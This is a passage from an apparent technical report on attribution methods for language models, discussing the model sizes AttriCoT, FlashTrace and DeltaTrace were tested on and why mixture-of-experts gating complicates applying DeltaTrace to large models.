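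It is less clear how good the explanations would be. The main tests of AttriCoT, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Achtibat and colleagues tested a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 47 billion parameters, but on it they checked only whether the scores picked out the answer in a passage. The AttriCoT experiments used GPT-OSS-120B only to judge other models' reasoning.

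The design of the largest models may cause more difficulty than their size. In a mixture-of-experts model, masking the prompt can change which sub-networks process a token, so the two runs that DeltaTrace compares may not use the same parts of the network. AttnLRP has rules for such models, but Liang and colleagues give no rule for the gating function that chooses the sub-networks. Anyone who wants to use DeltaTrace on a model like DeepSeek-V4 Pro would first have to work out and test such a rule.
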